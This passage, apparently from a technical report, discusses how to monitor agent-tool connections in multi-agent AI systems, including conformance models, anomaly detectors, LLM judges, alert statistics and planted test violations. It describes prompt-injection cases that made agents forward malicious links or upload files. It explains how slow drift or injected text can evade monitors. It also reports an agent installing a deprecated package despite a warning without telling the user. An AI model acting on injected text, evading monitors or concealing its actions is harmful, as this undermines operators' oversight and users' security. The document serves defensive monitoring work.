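The list of components is still complete, because the developer supplied all of them. The service's reply also includes each search and the tools it returned, so the harness can log which definitions reached the model. But code analysis cannot predict which tool the model will request for invoice 881, because a single line of the harness may carry out every tool call, with the tool's name as a variable that the model fills in. The analysis can only show that this line may call any of the connected tools. Errico and colleagues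 add that operators want some of this variation, since they expect an agent to try another approach after an error.

Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, concludes that when a model partly determines a program's control flow, observing the running system matters as much as inspecting its code. The conclusion is based on a review of research and vendors' documents, not on experiments, but it follows from how the harness works.

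Tool search makes absences, already weak evidence, even harder to interpret, because it adds another reason a permitted link might go unused. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a company-wide gateway with its own search tool, in which a poorly described tool may seldom appear in the results, and the gateway cannot detect this. If the payer stopped calling `get_payee` under such a system, the cause might be that someone had reworded the tool's description.

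### Discovery from an open set

In open discovery, an agent can find tools that nobody entered in its configuration. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) describes a system for scientific research that scans chosen ranges of network ports for MCP servers before each task. A laboratory can add a statistics program or an instrument by starting a server within those ranges, without changing Mimosa's core program. *AutoMOOSE* describes a milder version, in which a tool added to the central registry becomes available to every agent whose system prompt permits its use.

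Suppose a search of this kind finds a new server with 40 tools on the accounts-payable company's network. With three agents, that adds 3 × 40 = 120 possible agent-tool links to the original 36. The company considered 36 of the resulting 156 links, or 23%, when it wrote its list. Default deny still forbids the other 120, so the monitor can classify every call. But because nobody at the company has considered those links, the list contains no information about which would be useful or dangerous.

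The same 120 links would pass under a different default. In *On Adequate Behavior-based Architecture Conformance Checks*, Nicolaescu, Lichter and Hoffmann describe a setting in ARAMIS, the run-time conformance checker, for calls that involve components missing from the model. When they tested ARAMIS on an insurance program, the program's architect chose to allow such calls because the model already contained every part that mattered. That choice was reasonable for a program whose developers had chosen its parts, but it would be a mistake in a system with open discovery.

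Discovery can also make one change look like two unrelated ones. If the new server offers a tool called `lookup_invoice`, the reader's model may use it instead of `get_invoice`. The comparison with the permitted links then produces a divergence for the new tool and an absence for the old one, but does not show that one replaced the other. An investigator would have to notice that both began on the same morning.

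Listing more links in the model is unrealistic when agents can choose tools from the public internet. *A Large-Scale Evolvable Dataset for Model Context Protocol Ecosystem and Security Analysis*, by Lin, Ruan and colleagues, presents a dataset of about 14,000 MCP servers. Even with only one tool per server, a model with three agents would need 42,000 links to cover them.

Even a familiar server may not be a single fixed component. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* reports that, since the July 2026 revision of MCP, any copy of a server can answer any request. An operator can therefore put many copies behind an ordinary load balancer. If a provider updates those copies one at a time, two calls a second apart may run different code. The architecture model should therefore represent the service as a whole, and the company should ask the provider how it rolls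 out updates.

### Choice learned in training

An agent can also connect to a component whose name came from its model's training data. Researchers at Glow Labs, part of a security company, examined transcripts of AI coding sessions and found agents setting up MCP servers that their maintainers had abandoned, a pattern they call MCPhantom. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of the sessions studied, the agent appears to have taken the old server's name from training data, and that in the other 2%, the user had asked for it by name.

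The researchers looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. The 98% is the share of those sessions in which the server's name came from training data, and it does not show how often agents choose deprecated servers. For example, if 1,000 users asked an agent to set up a server, the figure would be 98% whether 50 of them got a deprecated one and 49 of those names came from training data, or 500 did and 490 of the names came from training data. The article does not state how many sessions the researchers examined.

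In one documented case, an agent was asked to set up a GitHub server and chose an old reference server from Anthropic over the one GitHub maintains. The old server is in an archived repository, with a notice that it will receive no security updates. The same pattern appeared in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and two other Claude products, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

These choices matter because Glow found four high-severity faults in the old reference servers. The most serious is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Hostile text can make the agent use this server to start any program, so a user who approved web browsing has in effect approved running any program. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Help Net Security reports no known exploitation. The deprecated packages that Glow counted have been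 downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, though agents presumably did not start all of those downloads.

The agent's choice leaves no trace in the operator's files until the agent acts on it, which makes it difficult to include in an architecture model. The package name is not in the agent's source code, its prompt or the user's request. Even after installation, the usual software inventories can miss the package, because the agent starts the server with `npx`, which downloads and runs a package without adding it to a project's list of dependencies. Security software on the machine records a trusted program fetching a public package, which is routine on a developer's computer. Replacing the language model with a newer one may also change the agent's likely choices, while every configuration file stays the same.

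Telling the agent to check first is not a reliable remedy. In one session the agent looked up the package, received a message that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not inform the user. Glow's researcher Nadav Claude Cohen describes four groups that could intervene:

- Makers of harnesses could refuse deprecated servers or warn about them, but this protects only the users of harnesses that do it.
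- Makers of models could update what the models have learned, which Cohen thinks unlikely because of the expense.
- The packages' owners could repair the faults, which would protect everyone still using the servers.
- Security companies could run a check just before the harness carries out an installation, using hooks that many harnesses already support.

Glow has an interest in the last of these, though an operator can also adopt it without waiting for anyone else. The packages cannot be deleted because npm allows removal only if a package has fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, a single owner and no public dependents. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week and six owners.

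The researchers recommend approving one server for each service and checking whether npm marks it as deprecated as part of the approval. Comparing configuration files against this inventory would then identify the old GitHub server as an unknown component.

### Components that the system creates

Components that an agent creates while running are the hardest to list in advance. A current example is Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, in which Claude writes a script that calls several tools. In Anthropic's illustration, the script retrieves the expenses of 20 employees, compares them with their budgets and returns only the names of those who overspent. Such a script may run only once, before anyone could add it to an inventory of approved programs.

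This design keeps the script's connections visible. The script pauses at each tool call, and the developer's program receives a request whose `caller` field identifies the script as the source. A developer must also mark each tool that scripts may call. The company could therefore let the reader write scripts and still check every `get_invoice` call as usual. A script that the reader ran in an ordinary terminal would not produce this field.

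New sub-agents enlarge the model faster than new scripts do. If the coordinator started five sub-agents, the company would have eight agents, with 8 × 12 = 96 agent-tool links and 8 × 7 = 56 delegation links. The company can limit this growth by requiring the harness to give each new agent an existing role. A sixth reader would then need a delegation record, like any other agent, but no new rules.

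Some research systems save the code they write. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that stores working programs in a library and reuses them in later tasks. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a model writes new agents as code, tests them and stores the results as material for further designs. A saved program is easier to monitor than a temporary script because the company can fingerprint it and require approval before its second use. But the risk also lasts longer, since an instruction from one hostile invoice could remain in the library and affect every later invoice.

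Software that generates its own parts caused problems for conformance checking before language models did. When Nicolaescu and colleagues ran ARAMIS on its own program, it reported that two components had bypassed the database manager, but they inspected the code and found no such calls. The report was wrong because a widely used library had generated extra classes at runtime, with unpredictable names, and ARAMIS could not assign them to any component in the model. A monitor for agents will have the same problem whenever it identifies components by names generated at runtime.

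### Why observed runs do not cover possible runs

If code analysis cannot predict an agent's choices, an operator might run the agent on many tasks and build the architecture model from what it does. However, it is hard to tell when the runs are enough. Nicolaescu and colleagues propose scenario coverage as a measure of this.

A scenario is a described piece of work, such as creating an insurance policy. Experts give each scenario a weight from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (very relevant) and may also list the contexts in which it can occur, since a program can behave differently depending on what happened before. The coverage of a run is:

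coverage = (sum of weight × contexts tried) / (sum of weight × contexts listed)

The insurance program had about 2.5 million lines of code. Its architect listed five scenarios of weight 2 and one of weight 3. One of the weight-2 scenarios had three contexts and every other scenario had one, so the maximum score was 4 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 17. The first monitored run covered the five weight-2 scenarios in one context each and scored 10, a coverage of about 0.59. A second run covered all six scenarios, including two of the three contexts for the scenario that had three, which raised the score to 15 and the coverage to 0.88.

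The two runs show that missing activity can be misleading. In the first run, two components were never active and four expected interactions were missing. The architect could not tell whether developers had ignored that part of the design or the run had not reached it. After the second run, the architect confirmed five violations. Two were calls to the components that had been inactive in the first run, so that run could not have revealed them.

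Even the second run executed only 34% of the program's statements. The architect was satisfied because the scenarios included the most important relations, so the measure depends heavily on expert judgement about what is relevant. It also requires a finite list of scenarios and contexts. The company could list a few for the reader, such as an invoice from a new supplier or one with no matching order. But a language model's context is the full text it receives, including whatever a stranger wrote in an e-mail, and nobody can list every possible text.

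The same text can also lead to different choices on different occasions. Suppose the reader has a 1% chance of trying a forbidden tool on any invoice, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in a test of 100 invoices, and 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, in a test of 300. At 40 invoices a day, the reader would make an attempt every two and a half days on average. The risk would be higher with an attacker's invoice, because attackers do not choose their text at random. A new version of the model may also have a different rate, so earlier test runs are weak evidence about it.

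### Rules about types of component

One response is to write rules about kinds of components, so that existing rules cover new components. Software architects call a set of such rules an architectural style. For example, in a pipeline style, each stage passes data to the next, whatever the stages do.

Georgiadis, Magee and Kramer (2002), in *Self-Organising Software Architectures for Distributed Systems*, used constraints of this kind for systems whose components come and go. Each component has a manager that keeps a copy of the current configuration. When a component joins or leaves, the managers choose new connections that satisfy the constraints, without a central controller. A configuration that nobody specified in advance can therefore still be shown to follow the rules, which is not possible with a fixed list. However, every manager has to receive the changes in the same order. The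 managers also apply the constraints in their own code, whereas an agent system needs a component outside the model to enforce them.

The company's attribute rules already work this way. Suppose the new server is a document archive with 40 tools, and the company labels 12 as reading invoices, 8 as writing invoices and 20 as handling contracts. Under the existing rules, the reader agent can use the 12 tools that read invoices, and the payer can use those 12 plus the 8 that write invoices. The coordinator still has no tools, and no agent can use the contract tools because no rule mentions contracts. By assigning 40 labels, the company has decided all 120 new links between agents and tools, allowing 32 and forbidding 88.

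The labels determine whether those are the right 32, so they need the same approval as rules. The payer receives 20 new tools without a separate decision, though it may not need them. Components that an agent creates are especially hard to label, because the agent is often the only source of information about them a second after they appear. The agent should not label its own work, for the same reason that it should not approve its own permissions. It is safer to give a new script no authority of its own and check each of its calls under the role of the agent that wrote it.

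### Models updated at run time

A second response is to keep updating the model to match the system, an approach researchers call models at run time. In a common version, a control loop monitors the system, analyses the results, plans a change and carries it out, using the model as a shared store of knowledge. The company could have a program add the archive server to the model when it appears in a configuration file, add its 40 tools when the harness lists them and remove the server and its tools when the server disappears.

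This restores the accurate list of components that an investigator needs, but the list can never be perfectly current. The enterprise gateway described above updates its search index every 15 minutes, so its agents may work from an old description of a changed tool for up to that long. Components that exist only briefly can appear and vanish between updates.

The greater danger is that the model may learn to accept an unauthorised link. Suppose the monitor builds its model from observation and accepts any link that it sees on three separate days. If the payer makes its forbidden calls to `match_order` on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the monitor stops reporting them by Thursday, although nobody has approved the link. An attacker who knew the rule could use a new connection harmlessly for three days before using it to cause damage. Statistical baselines have a similar weakness.

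Sun and colleagues criticise models at run time for the opposite reason. They accept that such a model can follow changes in a system's structure, but object that it does not learn from an agent's experience and so cannot help the agent improve. That is a fair complaint about a system meant to adapt, but the lack of learning is an advantage in a security monitor, because a model that only records changes can report the payer's new link without approving it. The company can keep its model accurate without letting the program approve new links if the program updates only the inventory of what exists and people make every change to the list of what is permitted.

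### Closed registries

The third response is to close the set. Errico and colleagues recommend private registries or gateways through which an organisation offers its users only the servers it has reviewed. In *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production*, aicentral reports that Salesforce's agent product works this way, with an allowlist that lets administrators decide which MCP servers users may register and which tools are available.

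A registry can also control when a component is available. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) proposes five states for agents that find each other by capability:

| State | Condition | Can others discover the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Registered, with no test results | No |
| Approved | Passed initial tests | Internally |
| Published | Passed tests for production use | Yes |
| Deprecated | Performing worse, or replaced | Yes, with a warning |
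| Retired | Withdrawn, with test history kept | No |

A closed registry makes the list of components finite again, so the company can work out every possible link, and any unregistered component is an exception worth investigating. The registry limits the consequences of the model's choices to components that somebody has examined, although the company still cannot predict those choices.

MCPhantom suggests a weakness in the deprecated state, in which an agent remains discoverable and its users receive a warning. npm treats deprecated packages in much the same way, and in one of Glow's sessions an agent received that warning and installed the package anyway. A registry for agents should therefore refuse new connections to deprecated components and give existing users a fixed time to stop using them. Removing a component from search results is also not enough if an agent already has its name.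 An agent with a terminal can run `npx` with a package name from its training data without consulting the registry, so the harness, or a network filter that blocks public package sites, has to enforce the registry's decisions.

A closed registry prevents open discovery. Mimosa is designed to let a laboratory add an instrument without waiting for anyone to edit a central program, and a closed registry reintroduces that wait. The accounts-payable company would lose little because its agents do the same work every day, and the restriction could prevent an expensive mistaken payment. A research group whose agents regularly need unfamiliar software would lose much more. It might keep a closed registry for tools that write data or spend money and permit open discovery for tools that run in isolation on public data.

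### A fixed model as a statement of permission

These difficulties mostly make the architecture model less reliable as a description of the system. They affect it much less as a statement of what the company permits. After the archive server joins the network, there are 156 possible agent-tool links and 6 possible delegation links, and the company's list still permits only eleven of them. The list is a poor guide to what is on the network, but it still determines whether each of the 162 links is permitted.

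*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) defends fixed boundaries of this kind. It treats an architecture as a contract that specifies who is responsible for each part and what must remain true while the parts change. By its estimates, a business skill may change within hours or weeks, while the isolation boundaries around it may last for years. A rule that names a tool will therefore need editing far more often than one that specifies which role may move money.

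They also report some evidence from other researchers' work on an open agent runtime. Its developers kept one set of rules through six consecutive releases without having to weaken or redesign them, while the runtime's capabilities more than doubled. The central rule was that no action could take effect without a token issued by the runtime's control layer. The developers also broke the rules deliberately to confirm that their checker would produce an example of the failure. Checking a request took 0.021 milliseconds.

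This result is encouraging but narrow. It is second-hand and comes from one runtime, and the developers proved the rules for a simplified model of that runtime. It shows that a small set of rules can stay unchanged while capabilities grow, but not that the rules forbade everything they should have. Liu and colleagues state that their main hypothesis, that organisations can expand agents' capabilities and their computing capacity independently, is still untested.

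A fixed rule lasts longest when the company enforces it at a point that every route to an effect must pass through. Any payment must go through the bank server, whether the request comes from a listed tool, a discovered server or a script the coordinator just wrote. The bank server can require the payer's credential for `create_payment` in every case, which works as long as the other agents and their scripts can't access that credential. A rule that only forbids the reader from calling `create_payment` doesn't cover a newly discovered tool called `send_funds`. Default deny would stop that tool, but only at an observation point that records the call.

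The permission list will sometimes forbid a tool that the company would want its agents to use. If the reader requests the same unlisted archive tool every day for a month, the company should either approve it or find out why the reader keeps requesting it.

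## Flagging unusual connections and measuring the monitor's errors

Default deny either permits or denies every connection, but the monitor cannot always tell which applies, and the verdict is sometimes uninformative. A firewall log, for example, lacks the tool name needed to apply a rule about `mark_paid`. An attribute rule can admit 12 archive tools that nobody at the accounts-payable company has considered. An agent can also use a permitted connection in an unusual way, such as making six times its usual number of payments.

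In these cases the monitor can compare each connection with the system's normal behaviour and report the unusual ones. An unusual connection may still be authorised, so someone has to find the missing facts and check whether it is.

### First use and frequency

The simplest detector records each combination of role, tool, server, fingerprint and address in a table and reports any new one. It needs no training, and an investigator can understand each report immediately. However, it reports each combination only once, so if somebody dismisses a report by mistake, the detector will not repeat it.

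Counting how often a familiar connection is used can reveal a change in it. The payer makes 40 payments on a typical day. If payments arrived independently of one another, the daily count would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3, and an alarm set at 60 would go off by chance on roughly one day in 500. The company might need a higher limit at the end of the month. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests similar signals for groups of agents, such as sudden bursts of activity and unusual patterns of agents joining and leaving.

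A baseline that updates itself can hide a slow change. Suppose the alarm sounds when a day's count is at least 50% above the average of the previous 30 days, and somebody raises the number of payments from 40 a day by 2% each day. The average rises too, so the daily count never gets more than about 34% above it. After 90 days there are about 238 payments a day, and the alarm still hasn't sounded. An alarm fixed at 60 would have sounded on day 21. The company should therefore also keep a fixed baseline from a reviewed period, and require approval to replace it.

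### Anomaly detection on graphs of agents and tools

Separate counts for each link don't show how links combine. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, represent a system as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. Before the system runs, a language model reads the configuration and lists expected and suspicious behaviour for each role, and security experts correct the list. While the system runs, SentinelAgent builds a second graph from its traces and makes three checks:

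- Does each agent or tool behave as its role requires?
- Does any message or call contain hostile instructions?
- Does a sequence of steps match a known attack path?

If a path looks suspicious but the first two checks find nothing, SentinelAgent repeats them with a stricter threshold. If they still find nothing, it passes the case to a person. He and colleagues rejected the simpler design of treating every unexpected path as an attack, because it would cause too many false alarms.

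SentinelAgent was tested on two systems. One was an e-mail assistant that received a message asking it to reply and to forward the message to another address. The assistant did both, passing on a link to a malicious website. The attack used the same agents and tools, in the same order, as an ordinary automatic reply, so SentinelAgent had to detect it from the content and the recipient. In the other system, Microsoft's Magentic-One, a text file led the agents to run a script that uploaded a local file to an outside server. SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems, but the study gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the results show only that the method can work.

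Other detectors learn normal behaviour from data. *AgentTether* (2026) describes one that needs no examples of failure. During training, it learns to recover hidden fields, such as the tool and the role, from the surrounding graph and to reconstruct the graph's edges. It treats steps that it reconstructs badly as unusual. Security researchers already use this approach on operating system records. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes Kairos, a detector that predicts the type of each edge and combines its prediction errors with a measure of how rare the nodes are.

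#### Zavrak's comparison of features

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured which features matter for detecting attacks in MCP tool-call traffic. Each session is represented as a graph with one node per call. Edges join consecutive calls, and also any two calls where text from the first one's response appears in the second one's arguments. The main data set has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered a tool's inputs, its outputs or both.

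Zavrak scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used only metadata (tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response) reached about 0.64, while detectors that used the text of arguments and responses reached at least 0.89. The best result, 0.975, came from ordinary decision-tree methods that ignored the graph's edges, compared with 0.917 for the best graph neural network. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* reports a similar finding for operating-system records, where a one-layer linear model called VELOX rivals much more complex detectors, so an operator can reasonably try a simple method first.

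The weak result for metadata applies only to attacks that leave the tool names unchanged. If the reader calls `create_payment`, the violation appears in the metadata. The strong result for text may be too high, because the normal sessions came from eight models while every attack was on a single model. The detectors may have learned to recognise that model's output rather than the attacks.

The way researchers split data between training and testing can affect the results more than the choice of detector. When Zavrak assigned sessions at random, the metadata detector scored 0.898, but it scored 0.640 when no task appeared in both sets. With the random split, the detector had partly learned which tools belong to which task. Even a correctly tested detector of this type works only after a session ends, so it could identify a bad payment but not stop it.

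#### What happens when the model changes

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on groups of agents that solve escape-room puzzles. The puzzles have known answers, so a program can label every mistaken step. The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples and did not perform consistently across the five language models that ran the agents. The models also made different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 was always right when picking the next puzzle but was right only 46.2% of the time when reading clues, while GPT-5.4 was right 65.6% of the time when picking puzzles and 98.3% when reading clues. The study covers task errors, and nobody has shown that detectors of unauthorised connections vary as much. It still suggests that operators should retest a detector after every change of model.

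Retraining creates the same danger as a moving baseline, because any violation left in the new training data counts as normal. The company should remove known violations from the training data and test the new detector on past violations before using it.

### Predicting violations with a Markov chain

A detector can also estimate whether the current situation is likely to lead to a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) does this with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the system. Each combination of these facts is a state, and the expert defines which states are unsafe. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another, turns the counts into probabilities, and calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state. It intervenes if this chance falls below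 a threshold.

ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that a transition that has never occurred still gets a nonzero probability. Suppose the company has recorded the state "reader has opened an e-mail from a new supplier" 30 times, with four possible next states, and the reader never delegated to the payer. The estimated probability of delegation is (0 + 1) / (30 + 4), or about 3%. After 300 cases without a delegation, it would be 1/304, or about 0.3%. The estimate for a rare violation therefore depends heavily on how much data the company has.

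Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator and on a household agent, each time with 30 recorded runs per scenario or task. In the driving test it gave a warning before every violation. The threshold determined whether the warnings were useful:

| Intervene if the chance of staying safe is below | Longest average warning in any scenario | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
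| 0.5 | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At the threshold that produced no false alarms, warnings in one scenario came on average only a hundredth of a second before the violation, which counts as detection but leaves no time to act. Thirty runs is also far fewer than the 185 to 1,016 that Wang and Wei calculate are needed for even the weaker of their two statistical guarantees.

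ProbGuard does not update its chain while it monitors, so a violation that spreads slowly cannot come to look normal. But the chain becomes outdated, and if the company rebuilt it every month from recent runs, the moving baseline problem would return. If the chain's states do not include the tool's fingerprint, a call to a changed tool looks the same as a call to the approved one.

### A language model as judge

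A language model can assess a connection from descriptions and messages that a fixed formula cannot interpret. In *MCPShield* (2026), a model acting as judge receives summaries of a server's behaviour in a baseline period and a recent one, and scores the change from 1 to 5. It must also choose its reasons from a fixed list that includes a new domain, a change in the number of tools, a new process and a request for a key. The prompt states that a change alone is not malicious and reserves high scores for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. The system can reject a server whose score passes a threshold.

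This comparison can miss gradual changes if the baseline period moves forward. Suppose a server contacts one additional domain each month. Each time, the judge finds only one new domain, which the prompt describes as possibly harmless. After a year, the server would have twelve domains that weren't in the version the company approved. The provider could also rewrite the tool's description first, so that the new behaviour no longer conflicts with it. The company should give the judge the approved description and the behaviour recorded at approval.

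A judge is also open to the attacks it is meant to find. Sistla and colleagues point out that model-based monitors are probabilistic and vulnerable to prompt injection, and He and colleagues list invented findings, inconsistency and hostile inputs among the limits of SentinelAgent. Removing all outside text from the judge's input would reduce the risk, but Zavrak's results suggest that this text contains much of the evidence. The company can limit the damage by letting the judge raise alerts but not cancel alerts raised by rules. If text in an invoice then misleads the judge, the company misses only the alerts that the judge alone would have raised.

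Judge models are slower than rules. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes running fast rules first and sending only part of the traffic to a judge model. This saves time, but the judge model cannot catch a violation that the rules do not pass on to it.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a larger company with many agents records 2,000 new connections a month, and 4 of them are unauthorised. These numbers are invented. Its detector catches 95% of unauthorised connections and gives a false alarm on 2% of the others. In an average month it raises:

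- true alerts: 0.95 × 4 = 3.8
- false alarms: 0.02 × 1,996 = about 40

Only 3.8 of about 44 alerts are right, or 9%. In general, if *b* is the share of connections that are unauthorised, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is:

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A perfect detection rate would barely increase the share of alerts that are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about two false alarms a month, and 66% of alerts would then be correct.

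Published tests can conceal the problem because they contain far more bad cases than a working system does. The same detector, with the same error rates, would perform very differently on other mixtures:

| Cases | Share that are bad | Share of alerts that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's main data set | 86% | 99.7% |
| Ma and colleagues' test actions | 20% | 92% |
| The invented company | 0.2% | 9% |

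The number of false alarms also depends on what the detector scores. If it scored 100,000 separate calls a month instead of 2,000 new connections, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms. Real rates can be much higher. Zavrak cites a detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that gave false alarms on 66.7% of normal data.

One remedy is to alert only when two detectors agree. If each had the rates above and their errors were independent, together they would catch 90% of violations and raise less than one false alarm a month, so 82% of alerts would be real violations. But their errors are likely to coincide, because a legitimate new tool can trigger both.

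Whether 9% is acceptable depends on how the company responds to alerts. Investigating 44 alerts a month at 15 minutes each takes 11 hours, which a company might accept to find nearly four unauthorised connections. The same alerts would be a poor basis for disconnecting servers automatically, because about 40 of the 44 would be false alarms.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the company tests its detector on 25 harmless connections and gets no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 11%, the chance of this result would be 0.89²⁵, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 11% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. At 11%, the larger company would get about 220 false alarms a month.

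If the monitor makes no errors in *n* tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Claim the company wants to make | Tests needed, all without an error |
|---|---|
| False alarms on less than 2% of harmless connections | 149 |
| False alarms on less than 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Detection of at least 95% of violations | 59 |

Harmless connections are easy to collect, so the company can achieve the second row by replaying old records that somebody has checked. Violations are harder to collect because the company has to create them, and testing 59 of one kind provides little evidence about how the monitor handles another kind.

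The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the connections the monitor will meet. Running one harmless update 149 times violates this assumption, as does testing on tasks the detector learned from, as Zavrak's random division showed. The company should train the detector on data from earlier months, test it on a later month, and keep some tools and tasks out of training entirely.

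### Planting violations

A company seldom has enough real violations to test a monitor, so it has to plant some. Dutta and Moharir did this with written descriptions of agents, but testing a monitor requires changes to the running system. Each planted violation should have a harmless partner that resembles it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses such pairs to test a system that checks whether an agent's changing plan stays within its approved task. In one pair, both runs select unreviewed code and later send live traffic to it, but only the harmless run records a review in between. A monitor that rejected both runs would fail the test because it blocked the harmless one.

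Zhu and Wang's system committed no forbidden result in 48 bad cases and completed all 48 harmless ones. If the cases were a random sample, the formula above would allow an error rate of up to 6% in either group. But they were chosen templates, so the result is better evidence for the design than for any particular error rate.

For the accounts-payable company, the pairs could be:

| Kind of violation | Planted violation | Harmless partner |
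|---|---|---|
| Unknown component | An unlisted test server in the reader's configuration | A newly approved server, already in the inventory |
| Changed component | One altered word in the description of `get_invoice` | The same definition with its keys in another order |
| Wrong agent | The reader calls `mark_paid` for a nonexistent invoice | The payer calls `mark_paid` for a paid invoice |
| Undeclared agent link | The reader delegates an empty task to the payer | The coordinator delegates an empty task to the payer |

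The company should run each pair at different times of day and through every route it knows. It should also plant one slow-growing violation, such as the 2% daily rise in payments, in a copy of the records. Test records must carry a hidden label so that the company can remove them before it updates any baseline. Otherwise the test violations would gradually become part of the baseline, and the detector would stop flagging real violations like them.

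#### Measuring the delay

For each planted violation, the company should record when the connection first became possible, when an agent first used it, when the monitor raised an alert and when a person responded. The average delay alone can mislead. If nine alerts arrive after one minute and the tenth after two days, the average is nearly five hours, which is far from any of the actual delays. The median, the longest delay and the share of violations that the monitor reported before the first call are more informative. Zhu and Wang report prevention separately from detection after an action has taken effect, which avoids counting a late alert as a success.

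#### Measuring the share of connections observed

A detector cannot assess a connection that no observation point recorded. If the monitor records 80% of connections and detects 95% of the violations among them, it detects 76% of all violations, provided that violations are as likely as other connections to be recorded. Guardscope's tests show which types of action a control can check, but the company also needs to know how much of its actual traffic the monitor fails to record.

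Two independent sources can be used to estimate how many connections both missed. Suppose, for example, that the gateway recorded 900 connections, the harness hooks recorded 800, and 720 appear in both. The gateway therefore recorded 90% of the connections that the hooks did. If it recorded the same share of all connections, the total is 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. The two sources together recorded 980, so about 20 are missing from both. This estimate is too low if some connections avoid both sources for the same reason, such as those made by a separate agent program on an employee's laptop. Testers can check for such shared gaps by planting connections on unusual routes.

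### Responding to an alert

The company has six main responses to an alert, and it can combine them.

| Response | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record the connection and let it continue | No legitimate work stops | The connection stays usable until somebody reads the record |
| Hold the call for approval | The call has no effect while a person decides | Somebody has to answer promptly and carefully |
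| Refuse the call | It works at once, without a person | A false alarm blocks legitimate work, and the agent may try another route |
| Disconnect the component | It also stops later calls that the monitor might miss | Every agent loses the component |
| Revoke the credential | It also stops other programs that hold a copy | Everything that shares the credential stops |
| Review every call since the change | It finds damage already done | It takes the most staff time |

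How to respond to an alert depends on how likely it is to be right and how hard the flagged action is to undo. If the larger company disconnected servers automatically with a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would interrupt about 40 legitimate connections a month to stop fewer than four unauthorised ones. But the gateway should refuse a call that is confirmed to break a rule, such as the reader calling `create_payment`. For an unusual but permitted payment, holding the call is a sensible compromise, because a supplier can usually wait an hour to be paid, while the company might never recover money sent by mistake. An unusual call to a tool that reads invoices may only need to be recorded.

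ProbGuard's household test gives some evidence of how much useful work is lost when a monitor stops an agent. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent at its strictest setting, the unsafe share fell to 2.60%, but completion fell to 10.42%. When it instead warned the agent and asked it to reconsider, the figures were 14.07% and 47.74%. Warning the agent preserved most of the useful work but left more than five times as much unsafe behaviour as stopping it did. Warnings also depend on the agent's cooperation, so they are unsuitable if malicious instructions in an invoice may be steering the agent.

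After a refusal, the monitor should watch the same task more closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route.

A hold also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers or the facts change. In Zhu and Wang's system, an undecidable request does not proceed, and a change in the policy or the relevant state suspends the work until the system authorises it again. The company could likewise suspend a payment that somebody approved at 09:30 if the bank server's fingerprint changed at 09:40. Zhu and Wang accept the drawback that missing evidence can stop legitimate work.

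If an alert reveals a changed or malicious server, the company should copy the logs and the server's current files before repairing anything, because a repair can destroy evidence, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt the service that held its agents' message board. If the server could move money in the meantime, the company should disconnect it first and then copy the files. In either case, the company should then revoke every credential the server received, since removing a configuration entry does not cancel a token that somebody has copied.

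The review should start from the last time the fingerprint matched. Suppose the company runs its own bank server and checks the code every night at 02:00. The code matches on Tuesday and differs on Wednesday. The change could have happened at any time between the two checks, so all 40 of Tuesday's payments need checking, along with any later ones. If the server's replies also reached other agents, the review should also cover the calls those agents made afterwards.

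### Approval fatigue

Holding a call protects the company only if the approver considers the request. At the larger company, an approver who accepted all 44 held connections without reading them would be right 91% of the time, and so would see little reason to read them.

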